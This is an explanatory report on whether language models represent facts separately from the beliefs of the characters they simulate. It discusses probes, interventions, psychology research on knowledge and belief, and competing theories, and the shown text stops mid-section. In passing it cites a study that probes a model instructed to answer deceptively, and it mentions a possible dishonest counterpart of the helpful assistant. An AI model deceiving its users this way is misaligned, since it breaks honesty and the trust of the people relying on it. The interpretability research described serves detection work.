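# World facts and simulated agents' beliefs in predictive models of text

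## The question and the concepts it needs

A language model is a program that learns from a very large body of text to predict how a text continues. Much of that text is about people, and people are often mistaken. Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, use this example: "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red." After these sentences, "Anna thinks the cup is" should continue with "blue", and "In fact the cup is" with "red". The opening "The cup is" doesn't specify whether it refers to Anna's belief or to reality, and the models in their experiments mostly completed it with the real colour.

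Other continuations depend on the same two colours less directly. A photograph of the cup will show that it is red, but Anna will call it blue when she describes it over the telephone. If the text goes on "When Anna finally saw the cup, she was", a likely next word is "surprised", which depends on the two colours being different.

A model that gets all of these right has used both colours in some way. It is much less clear whether it represents the facts separately from what the people in the text believe, and whether it has to represent the facts before it can represent the beliefs. A practical question is whether the facts are easier to recover than the beliefs from the numbers inside the model. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, point out that any gap between a model's statements and its internal representations matters for methods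 of detecting deception.

### Predicting text and stating what is true

Developers begin by training a language model on a single task, a stage they call pre-training. They cut text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each point the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The penalty for a poor prediction is the loss:

loss = −log p(actual next token | text so far)

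Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine how it computes, to reduce the total loss over the training text. For example, if a story continues "Anna thinks the cup is" with "blue", a model that gave "blue" a probability of 0.9 has a loss of about 0.11 on that word (using natural logarithms), compared with 2.30 for a model that gave it 0.1. In this report, a *predictive model* is a language model trained to assign these probabilities.

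The formula includes the author's next word but not the colour of the cup. If the author is mistaken, lying or writing a novel, a model gets the lowest loss by predicting the mistake, lie or invention. Even a perfect predictor would therefore often output falsehoods, so a false output is weak evidence that the model lacks the corresponding fact.

Facts can still help with prediction, and so can an understanding of people. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) includes a short story completed by a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that had only been pre-trained. Linda wants her former colleague David to recommend her for a job. She doesn't know that David wants the same job, and he writes her a lukewarm reference. Marks and colleagues argue that producing this text requires a model of what Linda and David each believe and want, and of the story's implied author. As in the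 cup example, the plot depends on a fact that one character doesn't know.

One widely used terminology for such models separates the network from the people it writes about. In 2022 the pseudonymous writer janus proposed calling the network a simulator and the characters in its text simulacra. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (2023) adopts the proposal and stresses that the network keeps a distribution over all the characters that fit the text so far, narrowing it as the text grows, rather than settling on one character in advance. If a text opens "My cup is the blue one", the writer may be Anna, who is wrong, or somebody whose cup really is blue, and later sentences make one or the other more likely. Anna's mistake would not mean that the model is faulty. In this report, *simulated agent* means any person or character whose words or thoughts the model predicts.

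The word "simulator" can mislead if taken literally. The essay *You're not a simulation, 'cause you're hallucinating* gives examples of ChatGPT reviewing nonexistent films in the voice of famously truthful characters such as Spock. The essay argues that a faithful simulation of Spock would admit to not having seen the film. Plain token prediction explains the output better, because people who have not seen a film rarely answer questions about it online. Commenters replied that the model was simulating Spock in a world where the film exists. This reply preserves the simulator view but weakens it, because almost any output fits if the simulated world can be chosen freely enough. The word is safest when it refers only to the distinction between network and character, without implying that the network contains a working replica of the world.

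In a second stage of training, called post-training, developers adjust a chatbot's model so that its replies in a dialogue suit their preferences. According to Marks and colleagues, this stage refines another character, the Assistant, which users mostly talk to. Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete this account is. If it is even roughly right, a chatbot's plain answer to "What colour is the cup?" is also a character's speech, so we cannot treat it as a direct report of what the network represents.

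### Which facts, and whose beliefs

A *story fact*, such as the cup being red, is true within the text, and the model can get it from the text. A *background fact*, such as the Earth orbiting the Sun, is true in the actual world, and the model can get it only from training if the text does not mention it. Researchers usually call knowledge of story facts contextual and knowledge of background facts memorised or parametric.

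Anna is a *described character*, a simulated agent described in the text. When the model writes in an agent's voice, that agent is a *persona*. Combining the two distinctions gives four kinds of case.

| | Story fact | Background fact |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Described character** | "Anna thinks the cup is" continues with "blue", though the text has said it is red. | "Aristotle thought that the Sun travels around the" continues with "Earth". |
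| **Persona** | After a scene in which Ben repaints the cup red behind Anna's back, the model writes Anna's letter: "You will find my blue cup on the shelf." | The model answers questions as Aristotle and denies that the Earth orbits the Sun. |

Sturgeon and colleagues study the last kind. One of their personas is Darwin in 1882, and the claims they list for him include that a luminiferous aether transmits light waves. This claim is false, but someone of the period would probably have accepted it.

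The standard of correctness depends on the source of a fact. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) notes that following a false context is acceptable when the task is to be faithful to the context, but not when it is to be factually correct. If a story says that the Sun orbits the Earth, "the Sun" is the right answer to a question about what moves in that story. A method that finds "truth" in a model may be finding agreement with the text or agreement with the world, and a test on cups alone cannot distinguish the two.

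The two sources can also conflict. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) distinguishes three kinds of conflict: between context and memory, between parts of the context, and between parts of memory. The third kind shows up when a model answers the same question differently depending on the wording, so there may be no single stored answer about a background fact to compare with a persona's belief. The cup sentences give two colours for one cup, which is a conflict within the context unless "blue" is read as Anna's belief.

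An experimenter can learn more from output alone when the model describes a character than when it plays a persona. With a described character, the experimenter can ask what Anna believes about the cup, then ask about the cup itself, and compare the answers. A model playing a persona answers only from that persona's point of view. When a model playing Aristotle denies that the Earth moves, its answer doesn't show whether the model still represents the modern fact internally or whether Aristotle's view has replaced it. Distinguishing these cases requires further questions or an examination of the model's internal representations.

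When applied to Anna, "belief" has the same meaning as for a character in any story. Sturgeon and colleagues also apply the word to models, as shorthand for two measurements: what a classifier detects in the model's internal state, and how far the model defends a claim and reasons from it. They do not assert that the model literally believes anything. The text below uses "belief" only for simulated agents and "represents" for the model.

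### Inside the model

Nearly all the models in question are transformers, and a transformer consists of *layers*, stages of computation that run one after another. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on model internals, describe the structure as a running total. Every token starts as a list of numbers, and each layer adds something to the list:

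h(after layer) = h(before layer) + attention output + MLP output

The attention part moves information between tokens. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) part transforms each token's list separately and often adds facts learned in training. In the cup example, the list for "blue" at first reflects little more than the word. Some layers later, it may also encode that blue is a cup's colour and that Anna has this colour in mind.

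*Activations* are the numbers a model computes internally, layer by layer, as it processes a text. They change with every input, while the parameters stay fixed after training. The activations for one token at one layer form a point in a space with many dimensions. Individual activations are hard to interpret because one number often responds to several unrelated things, so researchers tend to look for directions in the space instead. For example, the activations for cups described as red might lie further along some direction than those for cups described as blue. A *truth direction* is a direction along which the activations for true and false statements tend to separate.

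*Attention heads* move information between tokens, and each layer has several. At the last word of "Anna thinks the cup is", a head computes a list of numbers called a query and compares it with another list, called a key, at every earlier token. The better the match, the more weight the head gives that token, and it copies over a weighted mix of the information the earlier tokens carry. A head that put its weight on "blue" rather than "red" at this point would help to produce the right answer. Labels that describe a head's job may not stay accurate. *Memory vs. Context?* reports work by Li and colleagues (2025) in which heads that favoured the context and heads that favoured memorised facts could swap roles when the degree of conflict changed slightly.

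A *probe* is a simple classifier trained to predict a property from a model's activations. A linear probe does this using a weighted sum of the activations. An experimenter could build a probe for Anna's belief by running the model on many stories, recording the activations at a chosen layer and token, labelling each record with the colour Anna believes is the real one, and training the probe to predict that label. A second probe would be trained with the real colour as the label. Beliefs and facts have to vary independently across the stories for the two probes to be usefully compared. If the stories contain only two colours and Anna is always wrong, her belief determines the real colour, so the second probe could simply reverse the first probe's answers. Barez and colleagues also recommend a control in which the labels are random. If a probe does nearly as well on random labels as on real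 ones, its success shows mainly that the probe is flexible.

An *intervention* changes the activations during a run and observes whether the answer changes as predicted. Steele and colleagues explain theirs with the cup. The model processes a text in which Anna believes the cup is blue, and would answer "blue". At the moment of answering, the experimenters copy in one small component of the activations from a second text, where the value is red, and leave everything else alone. The answer flips to "red", so that component has an effect on which colour comes out. Experimenters can also add a direction to the activations, or remove one. To remove a direction *w* from activations *h*, they subtract the part of *h* that lies along *w*:

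h′ = h − (h·w / ‖w‖²) w

These tests also have weaknesses. Removing a direction may change nothing because the model holds the same information elsewhere. A successful swap shows influence, but it may work through a route the model does not normally use.

### Why a successful probe is not enough

Suppose a probe reads the colour Anna believes in with 99 percent accuracy. This shows that the model contains the information, but not whether anything later in the model uses it. Barez and colleagues add that a probe can detect something merely correlated with its target, such as the last colour mentioned in the story, and that a sufficiently complex probe can find patterns in noise.

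A model can contain information that it doesn't use, even when using it would have helped. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) reports that on trials where a model gave the wrong answer, a linear probe on the final layer still identified the correct answer with an accuracy of 0.739, 37 times the chance rate.

Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) ran a closer test in *Decodability is Not Causality*. They took a truth probe for Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, which had been instructed to answer true-or-false questions deceptively, and broke the model's activations down into thousands of features. They ranked the features by how closely each aligned with the probe, and again by how sensitive the model's answer was to it. Only twelve features were in the top hundred of both rankings, so most of the features best aligned with the probe were not among those the answer was most sensitive to. Removing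 features that ranked high on both lists flipped the answer on 13 to 27 percent of statements, depending on how many were removed. Removing features that ranked high only for alignment flipped about 6 percent, and removing random features flipped 1 percent. The study covers one probe on one model, and the probe's direction, taken as a whole, does influence behaviour.

A model can also use information that probes mostly fail to recover. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found this in models that count objects in images. Probes recovered little about the count from some middle-layer activations, but swapping those activations changed the model's answer. A failed probe is therefore poor evidence that a model ignores something. Counting objects in images is quite different from the example of Anna and her cup, but the logic of the test is the same.

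### What "separately" can mean

A model represents belief and reality separately, in the weakest sense, if different probes can read them. Across stories in which the two vary independently, one probe recovers the color Anna believes the cup to be, such as blue, and another recovers its real color, such as red. A stronger sense is that each can change without the other. An experimenter could then change Anna's belief from blue to green inside the model, and the answer about the real cup would stay red. People also use "separately" to mean that the model stores the two in different layers, tokens or directions.

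None of these guarantees the others. Two colours could be represented at the same layer and token, lie along perpendicular directions, and change independently. They could also be represented at different tokens and still change together, because a later step computes one from the other.

Steele and colleagues report a case where the two senses give opposite results. They use the word *frame* for the standpoint under which a value is read out, here Anna's belief or reality. In one 7-billion-parameter model, a probe on the colour words perfectly distinguished colours in the belief sentence from colours in the reality sentence. But when they searched the colour's position for a component that controlled the answer about Anna, the one they found changed the answer about reality almost as strongly. The frames are therefore separate at that position by the probe's standard, but the component that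 carries the colour does not separate them by the standard of independent change, so that separation must come from somewhere else in the computation.

### What "first" can mean

The idea that a model must represent the world before it can represent beliefs is just as ambiguous. It may mean that, as the model processes the cup sentences, the real colour becomes available at an earlier layer than Anna's belief. Steele and colleagues cite a study by Bortoletto and colleagues that reports such an order, with representations matching reality in the earliest layers and a character's beliefs at middle depth. Background facts seem to become available later. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), early-layer probes for the truth of factual statements mostly detected whether a sentence was affirmative or negated. At layer 7, that difference explained about 0.38 of the truth-related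 variation, against about 0.1 for a direction that tracks truth in both kinds of sentence. The general truth direction became dominant only in the middle layers. An order in depth does not establish dependence, because a later layer may compute Anna's belief without using the earlier result.

It may instead be the claim that models learn facts earlier in training than beliefs. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, observed a related sequence in a one-layer toy transformer. Its training text tended to group true statements together and false statements together, so telling them apart helped the model predict what came next. The model memorised individual facts within a few steps but took much longer to learn to separate true statements from false ones along a line. The toy setting has no characters with beliefs, so it shows the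 order in which the model learned facts and truth, but not when a model would learn to represent Anna's beliefs. Larger models are harder to follow in this way because, as Barez and colleagues explain, internal representations drift during training, and a probe fitted at one stage works less well at another.

The claim may instead be a logical one, that representing a belief requires representing the fact. This is false for some beliefs. Given only "Anna believes the cup is blue", a model can complete "Anna thinks the cup is" by repeating the colour, and the text doesn't give the cup's actual colour. The model needs more information when the text doesn't state the belief. Suppose Anna watched Ben paint the cup blue and left the room before he repainted it red. (False-belief tasks, the standard tests in this area, have this form. A character misses a change, and the right answer follows the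 outdated belief.) To work out what Anna thinks now, the model needs a record of what happened and who saw it, which is already a good deal of information about the world of the story. It doesn't need the cup's present colour, because Anna would believe the same thing if Ben had never repainted the cup. It needs both colours only to judge that Anna is wrong, because a false belief is by definition one that differs from the fact.

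## The case that a predictor must model the world apart from what people believe

A model can repeat a belief that a text states outright without representing the fact the belief is about. But texts also report what happens to people after they form their beliefs, and those events depend on the facts. The main argument that a predictor has to model the world starts from these events.

In a 2023 online debate, one participant argued that a predictor must model the world apart from what people believe. The debate was about *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023), a Google DeepMind paper on methods of searching for knowledge in a model's activations without true/false labels. Participants disagreed partly about whether a model trained only on what people write could have any concept of truth beyond the writers' opinions.

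### The missing cookies

The argument uses a short story in which a mother bakes cookies and her children all say they want to eat the cookies in the kitchen. They don't know that their father has already eaten them all. The story stops as the children enter the kitchen, and the model has to continue it.

All the children expect cookies, so a model that averaged the characters' opinions would predict that they find some. In such stories, the children nearly always find an empty plate. GPT-4 continued this one the same way, adding that the children may ask where the cookies went. The participant borrowed the novelist Philip K. Dick's idea that reality is what doesn't go away. A sentence or two later, the plate will still be empty and the children will have changed their minds to match. A model that represents the plate can therefore also predict what the children will believe next, and probably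 whom they will blame.

The loss gives a measure of how much the plate is worth. Suppose that "no cookies" is the next event in 90 percent of stories like this one. In the other 10 percent there are some after all, perhaps because the mother kept a second tray. If a predictor gives "no cookies" a probability of q, its average loss in bits (the same loss as before, with base-2 logarithms) is

average loss = −0.9 log₂ q − 0.1 log₂(1 − q)

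| Predictor | Probability of "no cookies" | Average loss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Follows the children's belief | 5% | 0.9 × 4.32 + 0.1 × 0.07 ≈ 3.90 bits |
| Tracks the plate | 90% | 0.9 × 0.15 + 0.1 × 3.32 ≈ 0.47 bits |

No predictor can get below 0.47 bits without more information about the individual story. The 3.43-bit gap means that the plate-tracking predictor assigns about eleven times as much probability, as a geometric average, to what comes next.

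Moments like this are rare in ordinary text. If they made up one token in a million, a training text of a trillion tokens would contain a million of them, and ignoring the plate would add about 3.4 million bits to the total loss. Training therefore favours tracking the plate, although using the same parameters for something else might reduce the loss more.

The calculation also does not show how a predictor arrives at 90 percent. A model might have learned that the words "unknown to them" usually come before a disappointment, and it would have the same loss of 0.47 bits without representing the plate. The two methods give different predictions when the cue is misleading. Suppose that, unknown to the children, their father has baked a second batch, and only 10 percent of these stories continue with "no cookies". A model relying on the cue still assigns "no cookies" 90 percent, so its average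 loss rises to about 3.0 bits, while the model that tracks the plate assigns it 10 percent and stays at 0.47.

### One reality with exceptions

A model could learn another cue for second batches, then one for fathers who only pretend to have eaten the cookies, and so on. More generally, it could learn a separate version of reality for every kind of story and every storyteller. The participant in the 2023 debate accepted that this was possible but thought such a model would be complicated, hard to learn and poor at prediction. It is simpler to keep one reality and record everything else as small deviations from it.

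Fiction seems to work this way. In most fantasy novels water is still wet and fire still burns, and the author has to explain only the magic. Some of Greg Egan's mathematical science fiction novels change roughly one equation of physics. That is enough to make them hard to read without a physics degree, even though they still rely on the ordinary world for nearly everything else.

A rough count shows where the saving comes from. With 100 speakers and 1,000 yes-or-no facts, storing every speaker's answers separately takes 100 × 1,000 = 100,000 bits. A model could instead store one set of answers, which takes 1,000 bits, and a list of exceptions for each speaker. Each exception takes about 10 bits, because the model only has to identify one fact among 1,000 and reverse the stored answer. If each speaker differs on ten facts, the lists take 100 × 10 × 10 = 10,000 bits, for a total of 11,000.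 The advantage disappears once speakers differ on about one fact in ten.

This count favours a shared base, but the base doesn't have to be the truth. The description is shortest when the base holds the answer most speakers give for each fact. If 80 of the 100 speakers share an error, starting from the truth requires 80 exceptions for that fact, while starting from the error requires 20. The reason to start from the truth instead of a popular error is that later events fit the truth, so the simplicity argument depends on the cookie argument. Such events are common in stories but may be scarce for background facts, because a text can repeat a mistake about history or medicine without describing anything that would expose it. The opposing side holds that a predictor contains only speakers' viewpoints. Training also may not find the shortest description, although shorter ones are plausibly easier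 to learn.

Another argument starts from the writers. What people write depends on their surroundings as well as their personalities. Someone who keeps a diary writes about the flood in the week of the flood, and a perfect portrait of her character would not be enough to predict that entry. If w stands for a possible state of her surroundings, the probability of the next piece of text is

p(next text | text so far) = Σ p(w | text so far) × p(next text | w, text so far)

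with the sum running over all the possible states w. A good predictor behaves as if it had inferred the likely surroundings from the text and then predicted what someone in them would write. The equation holds for any probabilities whatever, so it doesn't show that a network carries out these steps. Proponents of the argument offer it as a way of thinking about predictors and don't expect to find it as a literal mechanism. They also don't expect a model to represent the whole world equally well. Extra detail improves prediction less and less, so they expect a fairly detailed picture of the writer's immediate surroundings and a much cruder one of distant events.

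### What a belief depends on

The diarist writes about the flood because she noticed it. If the water had risen and drained away while she slept, she would have written about something else. This suggests we can test whether a predictor must model the world apart from what people believe by asking what it needs to know about the world to work out those beliefs.

Write the events of a story in order as e₁, e₂, …, eₙ. The state of the story's world after the last of them is a function of them all:

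sₙ = F(e₁, e₂, …, eₙ)

F is the rule for how events change things. For cups, it says that a cup has the colour of its latest coat of paint. Now let A be the set of events that a character perceived. If she draws sensible conclusions from them, her belief is the same function applied to a shorter list:

b = F(events in A)

In the story from the previous section, Ben paints the cup blue (e₁), Anna leaves the room (e₂) and Ben repaints the cup red (e₃). The state is now red, but Anna perceived only e₁ and e₂, so she believes the cup is blue. Her belief doesn't depend on the cup's present colour because the formula for b doesn't include the current state sₙ.

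The belief is also enough to predict what the character will do. *Epistemology for Beginners*, a study of how children aged two to five represent falsity, gives the example of Maxi, a boy who believes there is chocolate in the cupboard. If he wants chocolate, we can predict that he will go to the cupboard, whether or not the chocolate is there. But whether it is there matters for predicting what he finds in the next sentence, when he opens the door.

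When a text states a belief outright, a predictor can get b from the text without using F or A. So the claim that a predictor must represent the current facts before it can represent a belief is wrong if taken literally. Interventions are needed to test whether real models handle stated and derived beliefs through different mechanisms.

Much of the case still holds, however. To derive Anna's belief, a predictor needs the rule F, which is knowledge about how the world works. If it can apply F to the events Anna saw, it could also apply F to the full list and get the real colour with little extra computation. It also needs the set A, and who perceived what is itself a fact about the story's world. If Anna is in the garden when Ben picks up the brush, her belief depends on whether the curtains are open and perhaps on whether there is a mirror in the hall.

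A predictor may also need earlier states of the world. Suppose Ben paints a cup red in the morning and green at noon. Anna looks at the cup at one o'clock and leaves, and at two Ben paints it blue. The text never says what colour Anna saw. To work out that she now believes the cup is green, a predictor needs to know its colour at one o'clock. An obvious method is to track the cup's colour throughout and record the current colour as Anna's belief each time she looks.

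Texts don't list the perceived events behind most of a character's beliefs. No author mentions that Anna has learned that cups break when someone drops them, but readers assume she knows it. By default, they assume that people's beliefs are true unless the text gives a reason to think otherwise. Children overapply this default. *Naive epistemics* (2026) notes that they mistakenly think other people have access to what they themselves know. To work out a character's beliefs under this default, a predictor starts from the current state of the world and restores the old value of anything that changed without the character's knowledge.

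Both methods give the same answer for the cup, but they work differently inside a model. Suppose the story mentions an oak table that Anna has seen and that nobody moves or changes. After the model has read the story, an experimenter alters its representation of the current state so that the table is pine. If the model computes beliefs from the current state by default, it should now continue "Anna thinks the table is" with "pine". If it built her belief separately, using what she saw, it should still answer "oak". In a model of the first kind, the current state is an input to most beliefs because this saves computation, not because it is logically necessary.

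### Knowledge before belief in humans and other primates

Psychologists and philosophers have a similar dispute about how people understand one another. On the traditional view, knowing something means believing it and meeting further conditions, such as being right and having good reasons, so an observer has to work out what someone believes before judging what she knows. In *Knowledge before belief*, Phillips, Buckwalter and colleagues (2020) argue that representing what others know is more basic than representing what they believe, and doesn't depend on it.

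Attributions of knowledge are *factive*, meaning that an observer can credit somebody with knowing only what the observer takes to be true. In the notation above, crediting Anna with knowledge of the cup's colour requires the current state and a mark showing whether she knows that part of it, while crediting her with a belief requires a second colour. *Actual Knowledge*, the same team's reply to its critics, uses this difference to explain why knowledge is easier to attribute than belief. An observer attributing knowledge can keep a single representation of the world, parts of which other people also know about. Because a belief can be false, attributing one requires a separate representation of the world as the other person understands it. This is the closest psychological counterpart to the argument for one reality with exceptions.

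Horschler, Santos and MacLean (2019) tested the difference directly in *Do Non-human Primates Really Represent Others' Ignorance*. Monkeys watched a person who saw a piece of fruit go into one of two containers before a screen blocked her view. In half of the conditions, the fruit then briefly left its container and went back in. In the other half, the container briefly moved off the fruit and back on. Everything ended up where the person had last seen it, so her belief was true in both cases, and an observer who tracked her belief would expect her to reach for the right container each time. Judging by how long they looked, the monkeys expected this only when the container had moved. They seem to track whether a person is aware of an object, without representing a belief that persists after that awareness is broken.

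Phillips and colleagues collect several other kinds of evidence. In one study, chimpanzees competing with another chimpanzee for hidden food behaved differently depending on whether the rival had seen where the food ended up. They did not distinguish a rival with a false belief from one who was merely ignorant. In another, chimpanzees and bonobos did not know which container held the food but had seen that a human competitor knew, and they preferred the container the competitor reached for. The apes could represent someone as knowing a fact that they did not know themselves. Children can often judge correctly who knows what at three, but they typically pass standard false-belief tasks at four or later.

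Adults show a related pattern in their response times. In *Evidence for evaluations of knowledge prior to belief* (2018), Phillips, Knobe and colleagues had people read about characters who were right about something, mistaken about it or ignorant of it. The participants then judged whether the character "knows" or "thinks" that it is true. They were faster with "knows", whether they attributed the state or denied it. The difference also appeared in French, although the French word for "think" is more common than the one for "know". If people judged knowledge by first judging belief, they should have answered the belief questions faster.

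The history of the focus on false beliefs also matters for tests of language models. Phillips and Norby (2021), in *Factive Theory of Mind*, trace it to 1978, when several philosophers objected to an early claim that chimpanzees understand other minds. They argued that a chimpanzee that picks the right answer may be relying on its own view of the world, and that only a false belief guarantees that the other individual's view differs from the chimpanzee's. Phillips and Norby think this standard is too narrow, because an animal can also keep track of what someone else doesn't know. They describe an experiment in which monkeys could steal a grape from a silent box or from one with jingling bells. When the experimenter could not see them, 12 of 14 monkeys chose the silent box. When he was watching, that preference disappeared, and 11 of 16 chose the noisy one. The monkeys' choices depended on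 what the experimenter could find out, even though no false belief was involved.

Critics argue that apes and monkeys understand others' beliefs better than Phillips and colleagues allow. In a commentary on the article, Kano and Call cite tests in which great apes and macaques looked ahead to where a person falsely believed an object to be. They propose that the abilities to attribute knowledge and belief are both evolutionarily old. *Knowledge before belief in non‐human primates* (2026) re-examines the same research and concludes that it fits better with these animals attributing beliefs than with their not doing so.

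The evidence from children also has problems, which Antilici (2024) describes in *Knowledge First*. Three-year-olds may fail false-belief tasks because of how experimenters ask the question. In the classic version, Sally puts a marble in a basket, and another girl moves it to a box while Sally is away. Most three-year-olds say that Sally will look in the box. When experimenters asked where she would look *first*, most correctly said the basket. The easier knowledge tasks are also ambiguous. Children correctly say that Polly doesn't know what is in a drawer she has never looked inside. But Polly also has no belief about what is in it, so a child who understood only belief could give the same answer.

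Antilici also accuses the knowledge-first side of a double standard. If failing a false-belief task shows that a child has no idea that minds can misrepresent things, the child also lacks the adult concept of knowledge. If a looser ability to track knowledge is enough, a looser ability to track belief should be enough too, and three-year-olds have that ability. They can use a girl's belief about where her cat is to predict where she will look, provided they don't know where the cat really is. In Western samples, children pass this task before the one about Polly, though Chinese and Iranian children do not show that order. This is a serious objection to the claim about development, and we can't use the response times to answer it because they come from adults.

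Rakoczy and Proft (2022), in *Knowledge before belief ascription*, offer a compromise. They accept that a basic ability to track who has witnessed an event comes first. Attributing full knowledge is more demanding, because knowledge depends on how a person thinks of a thing. If Eve sees Clark Kent enter a house, she knows that Superman is inside only if she knows that they are the same man. Children begin to handle such cases at around four, when they also begin to handle false beliefs. Rakoczy and Proft predicted that adults, who usually attribute knowledge faster than belief, would not do so in these cases. *Is knowledge ascription primary relative to belief ascription* tested the prediction in three studies with about 5,000 people, who were still faster to attribute knowledge. The adult evidence has therefore held up better than the evidence from children or primates.

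None of these studies involved language models, and their findings carry over only in part. Phillips and colleagues hold that knowledge attributions do not depend on belief attributions. The claim that a predictor must represent the world first would require belief attributions to depend on knowledge attributions, which doesn't follow. They also think that the ability to represent knowledge exists mainly for learning about the world from other people. It is poorly suited to predicting what others will do, since it gives no prediction for anyone who disagrees with the observer. A predictive model is trained only to predict, and a mistaken author's next word counts as much in training as a well-informed author's.

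Even so, a language model gets nearly all its information about the world from what people have written. A match report by someone who was at the ground is a better guide to other reports of that match than a rumour from someone who wasn't there. A model that can identify which writers were in a position to know will therefore predict later texts better, including texts by people who have not yet heard of the match but will soon learn the score.

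## The case that a predictor contains only viewpoints found in its training text

A model that can tell which writers were in a position to know has learned something about writers. One participant in the 2023 debate thought that this was all a pre-trained model could learn. Pre-training rewards a model for imitating the processes by which people produce text, including a novelist writing a character's lines and a crowd of volunteers correcting an encyclopedia page. On this view, pre-training never requires the model to separately store what it takes to be true itself, so a search inside the model can only find imitations of those processes.

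### A weighted average of opinion

According to this participant, the closest thing to a model's own knowledge would be an average of human opinion, which the model then adjusts to suit the speaker. In symbols, the model's starting confidence in a claim P would be

c(P) = w₁b₁(P) + w₂b₂(P) + … + wₙbₙ(P)

where bₖ(P) is writer k's confidence in P and the weights w add up to 1. When the model writes as Aristotle, it would first arrive at the modern consensus that the Earth moves, and then shift towards what a Greek of the fourth century BC would have said. The participant expected to find the average about halfway through the layers and the adjustment after it.

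The main argument for this view is that the model has no other source of information. Another participant suggested that a predictor would benefit from noticing when a character's claim is false. A defender of the view replied by asking what "false" meant here. A model could notice that a claim contradicts average opinion, but how could it notice that average opinion is wrong when it has no independent access to the facts?

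The cookie story was the answer to that question, because all the children are wrong and the plate is still empty. A defender of the averaging view can respond that the storyteller has a viewpoint too, and knows the plate is empty. *Goodbye, Shoggoth*, a January 2024 essay that develops a similar view at length, allows for this. It compares a pre-trained model to a stage that produces animatronic dolls, and it counts the author as a doll who controls the characters. The two sides then hardly disagree about story facts, since what an author decides about a story is normally true in it. They still disagree about background facts, where every author may be mistaken.

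The participant also conceded that "averaged" was the wrong word, because the process would be closer to Bayesian inference, which weights each piece of evidence by how informative it is. If the training text contains enough evidence for something that is useful for prediction, a large enough model could discover it even if no human had.

A predictor could be more accurate than any single writer in its training text in two ways. The first is that the writers' errors could cancel. Suppose 1,001 writers each answer a yes-or-no question and each has a 55 percent chance of being right. The majority is right more than 99.9 percent of the time if their errors are independent, but only 55 percent of the time if they all copied the answer from the same book. The second is that the predictor could combine facts that no single writer had. Suppose a farmer's diary records the dates of frosts and a merchant's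 ledger records the price of wheat, but neither writer knew how frosts affected the price. A model trained on many diaries and ledgers could learn the relationship, and would then predict both kinds of text better.

After this concession, the averaging view is a claim about how a model's contents are organised and no longer limits what they can be. The participant described a toolkit of elements, some of them true of the world and others merely common beliefs, such as points of Catholic theology or vampire lore. The model applies each element where it fits the context, such as "garlic repels vampires" in one kind of text and "water boils at a lower temperature on a mountain" in another. The participant doubted that the true elements would be stored recognisably differently from the rest, though facts that apply almost everywhere might be stored closer to the middle layers.

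The participant also doubted that the model contains a single agent whose knowledge researchers could extract. Post-training makes some characters much more likely, but it may leave others that appear only under unusual prompts, including a dishonest opposite of the helpful assistant. *Goodbye, Shoggoth* adds that all the characters draw on the same stock of knowledge. No character can know a fact that the network lacks, but a single character can use more knowledge than any real person has.

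### Inferring the author

Andreas (2022) stated the viewpoint position more precisely in *Language Models as Agent Models*. He claimed that a model predicting text sometimes infers an approximate, partial picture of the beliefs, desires and intentions of the author and of the people mentioned. He also claimed that this picture affects what the model writes, much as a person's state of mind affects what they say.

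In his model of how text comes about, a population supplies an agent with certain beliefs and desires, the agent forms an intention to communicate something, and the intention produces words. The world affects the text only through the agent's beliefs. The formula in the previous section summed over possible surroundings w, whereas this model sums over possible authors. If a text begins by offering the best evidence that swedes are sentient, a good predictor has to infer what else such an author would believe, even though the claim is false and rarely made.

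Andreas tested the idea on an artificial encyclopedia. A-type authors believe one set of propositions, B-type authors believe another, and O-type authors believe everything in both sets, even where they contradict each other. Each article consists of ten propositions that its author believes, and nothing in the article identifies the author. Andreas generated 10,000 articles, with the three author types equally likely, and trained a small recurrent network (an older design than the transformer) to predict them.

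Of the network's own articles, 31 percent were consistent with an A-type author, 33 percent with a B-type author and 36 percent only with an O-type author, which is about the right proportions. A linear probe on the network's state at the fifth token identified the author's type with 98 percent accuracy. If the two sets don't overlap and each token is one proposition, 98 percent is about the best possible score, because an O-type author will sometimes write five A-type propositions in a row by chance. When Andreas started the network from its average state during A-type articles, it produced A-type propositions 89 percent of the time.

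Radford and colleagues found a similar result with real text, in a study Andreas also describes. They trained a larger recurrent network on 82 million Amazon reviews without the star ratings. One unit predicted with 92 percent accuracy whether a review was favourable, and fixing that unit at one extreme or the other made the network write praise or complaints.

Andreas concluded that a model trained on people who disagree should not be expected, as a whole, to hold a belief about any proposition, and that beliefs exist only for the individual agents it is modelling at the moment. The encyclopedia supports this conclusion, but partly because of how he built it. No article depends on whether the A-type or the B-type authors are right, so representing the answer would not improve a network's predictions.

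One of his examples from GPT-3 is less one-sided because it includes both a character's belief and the fact. Pat, who has never seen the demonstration, watches someone drop a bowling ball and a leaf in a vacuum chamber. GPT-3 continued the story by writing that Pat expects the ball to land first, then added that this is incorrect and explained why. A defender of the viewpoint position would attribute the correction to the narrator, who sounds like the author of a physics textbook.

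### Truth as the mark of a kind of source

If a model contains only authors' viewpoints, it is puzzling that probes can separate true statements from false ones. Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2024) offered an explanation in *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*. No source is right about everything, but sources that are right about medicine and sources that are right about history tend to share features such as a formal style and agreement on certain facts. A model can therefore group them as one kind of source, and it separates truth from falsehood by inferring which kind of source a text comes from. Joshi and colleagues call each kind a persona, but the rest of this report uses that word differently, so "kind of source" replaces it here.

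On this account, a model that recognises a reliable kind of source can give the minority answer when that kind of source supports it. It can therefore avoid popular misconceptions, all of which it would repeat if it always gave the most common answer in its training text. However, the study still defines "truthful" socially, as consistent with facts that most domain experts agree on.

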